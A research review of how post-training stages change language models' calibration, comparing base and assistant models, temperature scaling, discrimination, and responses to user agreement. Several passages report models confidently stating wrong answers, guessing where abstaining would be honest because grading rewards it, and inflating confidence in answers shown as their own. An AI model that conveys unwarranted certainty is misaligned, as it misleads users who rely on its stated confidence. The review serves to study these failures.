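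Leng and colleagues' training runs offer a limited check on whether a reward model's bias reaches the assistant. Their ordinary training prompts didn't ask for confidence ratings, so the reward model's preference for high ratings couldn't directly affect training. In another run, they kept the same reward model but asked for ratings in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. For Llama3-8B, the AUROC of its stated confidence on science questions was 0.65 after the ordinary run and 0.50, no better than chance, after the run with ratings. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.55 and 0.54. The Mistral run used a penalty weight of 0.05 and the Llama run 0.01, which fits the formula, in which a heavier penalty gives more protection. But the Mistral run also used a learning rate one-fifth as high, so slower training could explain the difference between the models equally well.

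## At which stage of training confidence departs from accuracy

OpenAI's 2023 charts show GPT-4's calibration only before and after post-training, so they can't show which kind of training made it worse. Later studies have tested open models at stages in between, or trained copies of one model in different ways.

### Why base models are usually calibrated

During pretraining, the penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This penalty discourages overconfidence. Suppose that on some kind of question with two possible answers, a model gives one answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673, so training pushes the probability down.

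In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its penalty. They assume, but do not fully prove, that pretraining makes all the corrections that are easy to learn. A correction is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

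Researchers measured calibration in more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, even the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the assistant versions were overconfident.

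Base models lost their calibration on mathematics and became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the same answer, confidence in that answer is 60%, which is too low if such answers are almost always right. Feedback can't have caused this, because these models had received none.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining, so by this theory it should preserve calibration on questions like those in its examples. Reinforcement learning and DPO use other objectives, and the theory gives no reason to expect them to preserve calibration.

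### Six models before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open base models with their assistant versions on multiple-choice questions. To separate the effect of training from that of the format, they ran each assistant twice, once in the chat format, which divides a conversation into turns, and once with the base model's plain prompt. The middle three columns give the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' token probabilities.

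| Model | Base | Assistant, plain prompt | Assistant, chat format | Wrong answers, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 27% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 26% |

Training raised ECE for token probabilities by 13 points on average, and the chat format added just under 3 more. Accuracy also rose in all six pairs, by an average of 3.7 points from training alone, so some extra confidence was justified, but confidence rose far more than accuracy did. When the researchers asked the models to judge proposed answers, training also raised ECE by an average of 18 points for P(True), 16 for stated percentages and 11 for verbal ratings.

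A model that was completely certain of every answer it chose would have an ECE equal to its error rate. Both Gemma assistants came very close to this, and Qwen3 4B was not far off. (The paper describes counting all four options in this calculation. Complete certainty would then give an ECE of only half the error rate, so the published values appear to cover just the chosen option.)

The chat format seems to matter much more for high-confidence errors. Huang and colleagues counted these errors on factual questions, using a confidence threshold of 0.95. For Llama 3 8B, they found 18 in the base model, 637 in the assistant with its chat format and 108 in the assistant without it. They conclude that changes to the parameters account for most of the increase. In two of their three models, however, removing the format eliminated more than half of the errors. Raising an answer's confidence from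 94% to 96% hardly changes ECE but moves the answer over the threshold, which may explain why the two studies differ. The prompts also differed in more than format, since the base models were given two worked examples and the assistants were not.

### One model followed through every stage

The training stages can be compared using the Tülu 3 models, which are public versions of one Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, saved after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after training on checkable answers. Huang and colleagues gave all three versions and the base model the same 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the token probability of the answer, adjusted for length. Below, "near-certain" means a confidence of at least 0.95.

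| Version | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 1,445 | 63 | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | about 2,950 | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | about 4,741 | 621 | 12% |
| After training on checkable answers | about 5,482 | 852 | 13% |

A calibrated model should be wrong on no more than 5% of its near-certain answers. The base model met that standard, but no later version did. Over the whole training sequence, near-certain answers became about four times as common, while near-certain errors became more than 13 times as common.

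The answers each stage added to the near-certain group also seem to have been less reliable than those added by the stage before. About 89% of the net additions were correct after supervised fine-tuning, 83% after DPO and 76% after training on checkable answers.

Which stage looks worst depends on whether one counts the high-confidence errors it added or the factor by which it multiplied them. DPO added the most, 363 of the 789, compared with 195 for supervised fine-tuning and 231 for training on checkable answers. But supervised fine-tuning multiplied the errors by 4.1, DPO by 2.4 and training on checkable answers by 1.4. The model's choice of its first token also narrowed most during supervised fine-tuning. The base model's uncertainty about that token was equivalent to choosing among 38 equally likely options. That number fell to 17 after supervised fine-tuning, 9 after DPO and 7 after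 training on checkable answers.

The answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so length can't explain the trend. Scoring mistakes probably can't either, since two annotators checked 500 high-confidence errors from five other assistant models and confirmed that 493 were real.

The paper has more serious problems elsewhere. In one table, accuracy on these questions falls after post-training, from 55% to 46% for Llama 3.1 8B, but in another it rises on both of the question sets that make up the total. The same base model makes 38 high-confidence errors in one table, 23 in another and 63 in the stage-by-stage comparison. If accuracy did rise, some of the added confidence would be justified. The steady increase across the four versions is still informative because Huang and colleagues tested all four in the same way, but the exact multiples are not very reliable.

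The second lineage, based on Mistral 7B, is much harder to interpret. High-confidence errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The supervised version answered in full sentences of about 11 tokens, compared with three for the base model. A sentence can be worded in many ways, which lowers the average token probability, so even correct answers rarely reached 0.95. The fall to 13 therefore isn't evidence that fine-tuning reduced overconfidence, and the fifty-fold rise after it isn't a fair measure of DPO's effect.

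Nakkiran and colleagues largely avoided this problem by grouping answers by meaning. They tested a closely related lineage, also based on Mistral 7B, and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the supervised version were both better calibrated. In that lineage, calibration worsened mostly during preference training, whereas in the Tülu models it began to worsen earlier. Both results are compatible with the theory, since supervised fine-tuning should preserve calibration only when its examples resemble the test questions.

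Huang and colleagues also varied the amount of DPO, using 3,000 preference pairs to further train a Mistral 7B assistant that already made 1,615 high-confidence errors. After one pass through the pairs, it made 1,630. After eight passes, it made 2,409, and its accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 43.8%. This is the most direct evidence that DPO itself can cause high-confidence errors, because nothing else about the training changed. But the researchers describe the eight-pass run as a stress test, and one pass added few errors to a model that was already overconfident.

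### Three kinds of training on the same data

In a public model lineage, each stage has its own training data, so a difference between stages could come from the data or from the method. Xie and colleagues separated the two by training three copies of Qwen3 4B on the same material, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with reinforcement learning and one with DPO. The material covered seven tasks and included questions about whether the model's own answers were right.

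| | Average accuracy | Average ECE | Accuracy on trivia | ECE on trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.163 | 54.2% | 0.255 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 52.5% | 0.050 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 54.4% | 0.191 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 53.3% | 0.172 |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE). The paper's abstract reports that the other two methods made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell under both. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without making confidence more reliable. That can't be the whole explanation, because on trivia questions without supporting documents, the DPO copy became slightly less accurate and its ECE still fell by 8 points.

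Qwen3 4B had already been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident before the experiment began, so the comparison is better evidence of which methods reduce overconfidence than of which methods cause it. The supervised copy also had an unusual advantage over an assistant that learns to imitate polished replies, because it was trained to judge whether its own answers were correct.

The DPO pairs were also unusual in that the preferred answer was always the correct label and the rejected one was wrong or empty. DPO on these pairs did not make calibration worse, which suggests that DPO's effect on calibration depends heavily on what the preferences reward.

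### Rewarding correct answers alone

If training on checkable answers also makes models overconfident, approval can't be the only cause, because no rater is involved.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. They tracked its confidence on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, with eight attempts at each problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied much less from one answer to the next.

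Rising accuracy can lower ECE even when a model is becoming more overconfident. Ma and colleagues therefore also calculated a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\mathrm{PCE} = \sum_{m:\ \mathrm{conf}(B_m) > \mathrm{acc}(B_m)} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

The model was already badly overconfident on these problems, and the training made this moderately worse, raising its positive calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362.

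This is a small test, since the competition has only 30 problems. The confidence measure is also questionable, because the paper defines it as the product of all the token probabilities, which would normally be close to zero for a solution hundreds of tokens long. The published averages presumably include some adjustment for length. If so, they show that the model assigned higher probabilities to the tokens it generated, which isn't quite the same as having more confidence that its answer was right.

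Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. If a right solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is the total probability that the model gives to right solutions:

$$J = \sum_{y \in Y^{+}} p(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the problem and *Y*<sup>+</sup> is the set of right solutions. A model earns the same reward whether it puts all its probability on one right solution or divides it among several, so the paper's conclusion that the best possible model puts it all on one is too strong. But the reward does favour certainty about the final answer. This is harmless on a training problem, where the answer is right, but it becomes a problem when the model also commits to one answer on new problems that it can't solve.

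*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward harms calibration and can increase wrong answers on kinds of problems the model wasn't trained on. Consistent with this, high-confidence errors rose from 621 to 852 in the last training stage of the Tülu lineage.

Even so, this training doesn't make every kind of confidence less useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one Qwen2.5 assistant on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a stronger model's correct solutions, and another received rewards for right answers. They sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote, first among all of them and then among the most confident 10%. Restricting the vote to the most confident solutions raised the rewarded copy's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the imitating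 copy's from 59.8% to 54.4%. Yet the rewarded copy's confidence before it began to reason was worse than chance at indicating which problems it would solve. A single calibration figure for a reasoning model can therefore mislead readers who don't know when in the solution confidence was measured.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace confident falsehoods partly to pretraining and partly to how developers grade models. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast such one-off details with grammar, whose patterns recur often enough for a model to learn. A calibrated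 model can still name a wrong date, as long as it gives that date a low probability.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but the usual grading favours guesses. Suppose two models can each correctly answer the same 60 questions out of 100. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets a quarter of them right and scores 70, but also gives 30 wrong answers. A developer who chooses between them by accuracy will release the second model. Training on checkable answers can also reward guessing directly, because "I don't know" fails the check just as a wrong answer does.

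Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The variation is a sign that the model was uncertain, but a user who asked once would have seen a single date with no indication of that uncertainty.

The grading argument is a good explanation of why models answer when they should abstain, but a weaker one of inflated token probabilities. The guesser in the example could give each guess a probability of 25% and still score 70, so it doesn't need to be certain to get that score. The near-certain errors in the Tülu models must have another cause, most likely the pressure to settle on whichever answer gets the most reward.

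### How much of the damage comes from preference training

In the Tülu lineage, preference training accounts for 46% of the added high-confidence errors. In the Mistral lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, it seems to account for most of the miscalibration. It is therefore reasonable to attribute at least half of the miscalibration to preference training in assistants trained only on imitation and preferences. Its share is probably smaller in models that then train at length on checkable answers. These estimates are rough because they rest on two families of small models, and because DPO always came after supervised fine-tuning, so nobody in these studies measured its effect on a base model.

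Approval of confident wording does not account for all of that share. High-confidence errors kept rising when a program replaced the preferences, and DPO on pairs that rewarded only correctness lowered ECE. The harm from ordinary preference training must come partly from the general pressure to favour one answer and partly from whatever the preferences reward. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model, one on the original preference pairs and one on the same pairs with hedges and emphatic phrases removed from both answers. If raters' taste for confidence were the main cause, the copy trained on the edited pairs should stay much better calibrated.

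The preferences in these lineages often came from machines as well. Huang and colleagues' Mistral lineage used UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons judged by AI. The resulting overconfidence is therefore little evidence of how human approval affects a model, except where AI judges share human tastes.

### Larger and newer models

How far these results apply to the leading models of 2026 is uncertain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the reports on nine recent model families, though they caution that they may have missed isolated cases. GPT-4 was a leading model when it lost calibration in post-training, but it is now old. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 sometimes answered confidently when it was unsure, which suggests that the problem persists but does not show how large it is or which stage of training caused it.

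Across the six pairs, ECE rose less in the larger model of each family, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the problem shrinks with size. Larger models also make fewer mistakes, which lowers the highest ECE that overconfidence can produce. In the chat format, ECE was 54% of that maximum for the smaller Llama model and 53% for the larger, 89% and 82% for Qwen3, and about 100% and 96% for Gemma 3. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found that among overconfident models, greater accuracy reduced calibration error mainly by lowering that maximum.

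A leading model that answers 95% of a test correctly can't have an expected calibration error (ECE) much above 0.05 through overconfidence, even if it is certain of every wrong answer. A low ECE on an easy test would therefore be weak evidence of good calibration, and useful measurements need questions that the model often gets wrong.

Training methods have changed too. Xie and colleagues observe that nearly all modern models finish with reinforcement learning, so the evidence on checkable answers may apply more to current systems than the older comparisons of supervised and DPO models. Developers may also have added training that rewards calibrated confidence, but outsiders can't tell whether it worked unless someone publishes measurements.

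## Whether the information in a model's confidence is lost or only rescaled

Post-training may leave a model like System C, whose confidence we could correct using a record of its past answers, or like System B, whose confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have found some of both, and the results depend heavily on how they measured confidence.

### What a temperature can change

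Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a single number, *T*. In terms of the original probabilities *p*<sub>i</sub>, the new ones are

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If a model gives two options probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. Raising every probability to the same positive power keeps them in the same order, so the most likely option stays the same at every temperature. The model becomes less confident in its answers, but its wrong answers are not corrected.

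Researchers choose *T* using a set of questions with known answers. They usually pick the value that gives the correct answers the highest probability overall, though Kumaran and colleagues picked the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE).

When every question has two options, changing the temperature also keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC can't change. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested this by rescaling the saved yes-or-no scores of two models. Higher temperatures improved Gemma-31B's calibration, but the AUROC hardly moved for either model. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) points out that a rescaling that keeps the order therefore can't explain a difference in AUROC.

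With more than two options, temperature scaling can somewhat change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives its answer to one question 60%, with the rest split evenly among three alternatives, and its answer to another question 55%, with a single alternative at 45%. At a temperature of 2, the 60% falls to 41% and the 55% only to 53%. The AUROC on a multiple-choice test can therefore shift a little.

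The correction applies to probabilities read from the model, not to the way it writes. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), people more often set temperature by hand to control how varied the text is. High values spoil the text. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), most models produced far fewer valid outputs once the temperature rose above 1.5, and many of the values needed to repair calibration were higher than that.

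### Whether one temperature fits all questions

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reported early success with a single temperature, 2.5, on three separate tests of one assistant. One would expect this if training had stretched every score by the same factor.

Newer models often need a larger correction. Kumaran and colleagues arrived at a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose models as content moderators and found that the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for an OLMo model to 9.0 for a Llama model. A temperature of 9 lowers a confidence of 99.9% on a two-option question to 68%. These corrections reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but the researchers fitted each temperature on examples from the same benchmark.

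In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested temperature scaling when the examples used to fit the temperature differ from the test questions. They fitted temperatures for four preference-trained models on either similar multiple-choice questions or a general question-answering dataset. The table gives the ECE on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | No correction | Temperature from general data | Temperature from similar questions |
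|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

A temperature fitted on similar questions worked well for all four models, but one fitted on general data worsened calibration for two of them. This was a hard test because the general data differed in format as well as subject, but the result still counts against the idea that training rescales all of a model's scores by one factor. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, had already concluded that the shift after preference training varies. Their method predicts a separate temperature for each token and improved calibration by at least 10% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

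### Discrimination before and after training

Good calibration after rescaling doesn't show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. That requires comparing the AUROC before and after training, and few studies report both values. Only the last row of the table starts from base models, while the other rows start from models that had already had some post-training.

| Training | How researchers measured confidence | AUROC before | AUROC after |
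|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, preference training | Stated rating, 0 to 10 | 0.560 | 0.562 |
| Llama3-8B, preference training with some prompts asking for ratings | Stated rating, 0 to 10 | 0.560 | 0.522 |
| Qwen3 4B, DPO | Token probability or P(True) | 0.806 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | Token probability or P(True) | 0.806 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised fine-tuning | Token probability or P(True) | 0.806 | 0.879 |
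| Qwen2.5 7B, training on checkable answers | Token probabilities before reasoning | 0.594 | 0.320 |
| Several models, all post-training | Agreement among repeated answers | 0.78 | 0.51 |

The Llama3-8B figures are averages of Leng and colleagues' published results on six sets of questions, each answered with and without step-by-step reasoning. After ordinary preference training, this model's AUROC rose in six of the 12 comparisons and fell in the other six, although Leng and colleagues describe AUROC as lower after this training. For Mistral-7B, it fell more often than it rose.

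In the run where some prompts asked for confidence ratings, which let the reward model's bias reach the assistant, the AUROC fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The prompts themselves don't seem to be the cause. Leng and colleagues repeated the run with a reward model retrained to favour high ratings on good answers and low ratings on bad ones. When Llama3-8B answered without reasoning, its average AUROC was 0.55 before preference training, 0.51 after the run with the original reward model and 0.56 after the run with the retrained one. This is good evidence that rewarding confidence can destroy information, although the ratings contained little to begin with.

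Token probabilities lost less information in the Qwen3 4B experiment by Xie, Liu and Yao. DPO lowered the average AUROC by only two points, though the AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.63 on school mathematics and rose from 0.83 to 0.85 on trivia. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference. Supervised fine-tuning raised the AUROC on all seven tasks, which suggests that the model had more usable information than its original confidence expressed. But the experiment can't show how much information Qwen3 4B had lost in its earlier reinforcement learning.

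Information can also seem lost because of how researchers measure confidence. A model asked for "Yes" or "No" gives some probability to other words too, so Xie, Liu and Yao divided the probability of the chosen answer by the total for all permitted answers. This raised the average AUROC for Gemma 3 4B from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.75, but changed almost nothing for GLM-4 9B.

Stretched confidence is awkward to use even when the values are in the right order. In another test, Qwen3 4B looked up documents for a trivia question only if its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few of its confidence values fell in that range. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

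Li and colleagues obtained the AUROC of 0.320 in the table by measuring how sharply the model's probabilities favoured particular first tokens before it began to reason. A value so far below 0.5 means that the information was still there but the order had reversed, with higher confidence on problems the model would fail to solve. Someone who knew this could reverse the ranking and get an AUROC of 0.68, better than the original 0.594. Changing the temperature wouldn't do this, because dividing by a positive number can't reverse an order. In another copy, which learned from a larger model's token-by-token predictions, confidence was informative before reasoning (0.644), but late in the reasoning it became higher for wrong solutions than for right ones.

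### The fall from 0.78 to 0.51

Huang and colleagues found the largest apparent loss of information. They had models answer the same question repeatedly and measured how much the answers agreed in meaning. This agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in assistants, which repeated wrong answers about as consistently as right ones.

The two figures may not be comparable. The paper describes repeated sampling only for near-certain errors, and elsewhere gives very similar values, 0.54 and 0.52, for two assistants' answers with at least 95% confidence. If the figure for base models covers answers at every level of confidence, much of the fall comes from selecting near-certain answers, which are nearly all consistent, so their agreement can't vary much.

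Token probability still carried some information within that narrow group, with an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral 7B and 0.72 for Qwen3 8B. Discarding the least confident fifth of the near-certain answers would raise accuracy modestly, from 75% to 78% for Mistral and from 74% to 79% for Qwen.

The network's internal activity was more informative. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from this activity whether a near-certain answer was right. Classifiers using a layer near the end of Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.81 before DPO and 0.80 after ten passes of it. DPO therefore seems to have left the information largely intact inside the network, although the answer's probability only partly reflected it. Recovering the information requires access to the model's internals and questions with known answers.

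Adjusting the temperature can improve discrimination when confidence comes from repeated answers, because it changes which answers the model gives. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that a single fitted temperature improved both calibration and discrimination. Temperature helped less with the near-certain errors. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the AUROC only from 0.51 to 0.55 for Mistral 7B and from 0.51 to 0.53 for Qwen3 8B.

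### Token probability and stated confidence

Most users see only what a model writes, and the confidence expressed there usually separates right answers from wrong ones less well than token probability does. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), token probability had a higher average AUROC across five models than the confidence conveyed by the wording, on every dataset. In *Safety-Flag*, token probability was the best guide to which decisions a person should review, for all six models. The 2023 finding that stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probability is consistent with this, because a model can state a number close to its actual accuracy and still give nearly the same number for every answer.

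Temperature scaling doesn't fix the wording either. Zhou and colleagues raised the temperature to the maximum, and the models still produced emphatic phrases more often than hedges.

A stated percentage is easier to correct. If a model states a confidence *s*, the corrected value is

$$s_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

where σ again turns any number into a probability. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied this formula to a model that had been through training on checkable answers, using questions from the medical dataset MedQA. The best temperature was about 48. At that setting, a stated 95% becomes 51% or 52%, and even a stated 100% becomes only about 62%. The order survives, but the corrected numbers can't single out any answers as safe to rely on.

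Training a model to state better confidence values can improve its ECE while lowering its AUROC. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found this pattern with three training methods. The models tried only a few different confidence values for each question, so training had little variety to work with. A preliminary round of fine-tuning doubled that number, and both measures were then better.

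### An equal push with unequal results

Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and states 80 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones confidently. Preference training then multiplies its odds of speaking confidently by 7.4 in every case, which a 55% preference for confident wording could cause. The odds rise from 4 to 29.6 for right answers and from 0.25 to 1.85 for wrong ones.

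| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given confidently | 80 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Wrong answers given confidently | 20 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Accuracy of confident answers | 80% | 60% |
| AUROC of the wording | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Training raises confidence by the same amount for every answer, but it adds 45 confident errors and only 17 confident right answers, because most of the right answers were already confident. For a user who sees only the wording, the information is lost, because a confident sentence doesn't show whether the model would have hedged before training.

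Someone who could see the underlying probabilities could still undo the push by dividing the odds by 7.4. Temperature scaling wouldn't undo it, because the push adds a constant to the log odds, whereas a temperature divides them, and no division will bring the 65% back below 50%. So the right correction depends on what training did, and a poor result from temperature scaling doesn't prove that the information is lost.

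Asking repeatedly might recover some of the information without access to the probabilities. If the choice of wording were random each time, a right answer would be worded confidently ten times in a row about 72% of the time, and a wrong answer about 1% of the time. This would work less well with real models, because their right and wrong answers don't fall into two neat groups, and many of the near-certain errors that Huang and colleagues studied came back unchanged in every sample.

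Their published counts also show that real post-training doesn't raise confidence equally for right and wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of right answers with at least 95% confidence rose from 11% to 49%, and the share of wrong answers from 0.4% to 5%. The odds of such high confidence grew about 7.5 times for right answers and 13.5 times for wrong ones. In all five pairs of models, the odds grew more for wrong answers. This could still be only rescaling. Stretching the scale has the same effect as lowering the 95% threshold, and because most wrong answers start well below it, they can easily gain more in relative terms.

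Witnesses show a similar pattern. In the experiment with the football fan, the odds of high confidence were about 2.3 times as high after praise as after negative feedback for right picks, and 4.5 times as high for wrong ones. The usual explanation is that a mistaken witness has little memory to weigh against the remark. That explanation doesn't apply to the worked example, where confident errors increase more only because they started from a lower level. So if a model's errors gain the most confidence, that isn't evidence that approval affected the model the way it affects a witness.

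## What happens to a model's confidence when a user agrees with it

A user's "Yes, that's right" is the feedback to a model that most closely matches the officer's remark, because researchers can measure the model's confidence in the same answer before and after it.

Some rise in confidence may be reasonable if the user's agreement is informative. If a user confirms 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a "yes" multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.6, so a model that was 60% confident should become 69% confident. Agreement from someone who says yes to everything should not change the model's confidence. People often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so their agreement is usually weak evidence. To show that agreement inflates confidence, researchers need to state how reliable the agreement is or compare its effect with that of a neutral message.

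### Advice with a stated accuracy

Kumaran and colleagues tested models on questions about city latitudes. After answering, a model received advice that agreed, disagreed or was blank, and could then change its answer. The researchers chose the wrong options so that Gemma 3 12B would be right about 75% of the time. They told the model that the adviser's accuracy was somewhere from 50% to 100%, but the adviser didn't exist, and they chose its advice without regard to the right answer. They either left the model's first answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". The model faced each of 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations of advice, stated accuracy and answer visibility.

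The researchers measured confidence by temperature-corrected token probability and tracked confidence in the first answer even when the model switched to the other one. Reading token probabilities adds nothing to the conversation that the model could refer back to. Witnesses have to be asked how certain they are, and asking before the feedback can weaken its effect.

When the first answer was hidden, agreeing advice moved confidence about 1.1 times as far as Bayes' rule warrants, and opposing advice about 2.6 times as far. In the earlier example, where the model is 60% confident and the adviser is 70% accurate, agreement should raise confidence by 18 points and would raise it by about 20 at the average ratio. Disagreement should lower it by 21 points but would lower it by 54 at the average ratio, to about 6%.

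The table shows the average gap between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence that Bayes' rule would give. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Gemma responded almost correctly to agreement but far too strongly to disagreement. Even when the advice had a stated accuracy of 50%, which makes it worthless on a two-option question, opposing advice made the model switch more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77%. By contrast, praise affects eyewitnesses much more than criticism does.

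A model can respond almost correctly to agreement and still end up overconfident. The imaginary adviser agreed with wrong answers as readily as with right ones, so its real accuracy was no better than chance. If a calibrated model raises its confidence from 60% to 80% because of such advice, it is still right only 60% of the time. The error comes from the false description of the adviser rather than from the model's reasoning. Much the same could be true of a witness who feels surer after an officer's praise, which is why the witness experiments ask how certain witnesses were earlier.

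### The effect of seeing its own answer

The largest overconfidence in the table, 0.21, occurred when the model was shown its first answer and given no advice, a condition in which it never changed its answer. Opposing advice made it change its answer 39% of the time when the first answer was visible, compared with 85% when it was hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for this choice-supportive bias. To check whether the model was simply copying the answer it saw, they gave it an easy question about which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the visible answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% when the answer was its own. They also tested whether the model gives more weight to text in the conversation than to knowledge in its parameters, but the bias was about as strong when the questions concerned invented cities whose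 latitudes were all listed in the prompt.

Gemma stuck more closely to a visible answer when it appeared to be its own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another language model, Gemma switched 33% of the time, about as often as when it saw no answer (31%). Larger and better-known models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, also stuck more closely to their own visible answers.

In a related experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The table shows how much higher the model's confidence was, on average, when the answer appeared as its own.

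| Method | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Stated percentage | +0.18 | +0.11 |
| Verbal scale | +0.27 | +0.22 |

The difference was positive for every model and method, ranging from under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B's percentages to 46 points for Qwen3 30B's verbal ratings. It also appeared in school mathematics and in questions with no listed options. A model's confidence in the four options for one question should add up to 100%. The total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's turn.

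The experiment tests the effect of presenting an answer as the model's own, whether or not the model wrote it. The researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, so most of these "own" answers were ones the model wouldn't have chosen. The percentage test also changed the wording of the question from "the answer" to "your answer". Even so, the result is evidence against a simple tendency to please the user, which should have made the models more confident in answers that came from the user, not less.

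Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, while token probability tracks whether the answer is right. This may explain why the gap is widest for the verbal scale, since an answer already in the assistant's turn looks like a commitment.

Confidence can also rise over a longer exchange without any approval, even when the other side only argues back. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models and had each debater privately rate its chance of winning after each of three speeches. The average rose from 73% to 83%, although the two sides' chances can't add up to more than 100%. When the researchers had models debate copies of themselves and told them their chance was exactly 50%, the average still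 rose from 50% to 57%. Each model could see its own earlier speeches, so the rise may have the same source as Gemma's overconfidence, but the study didn't test this.

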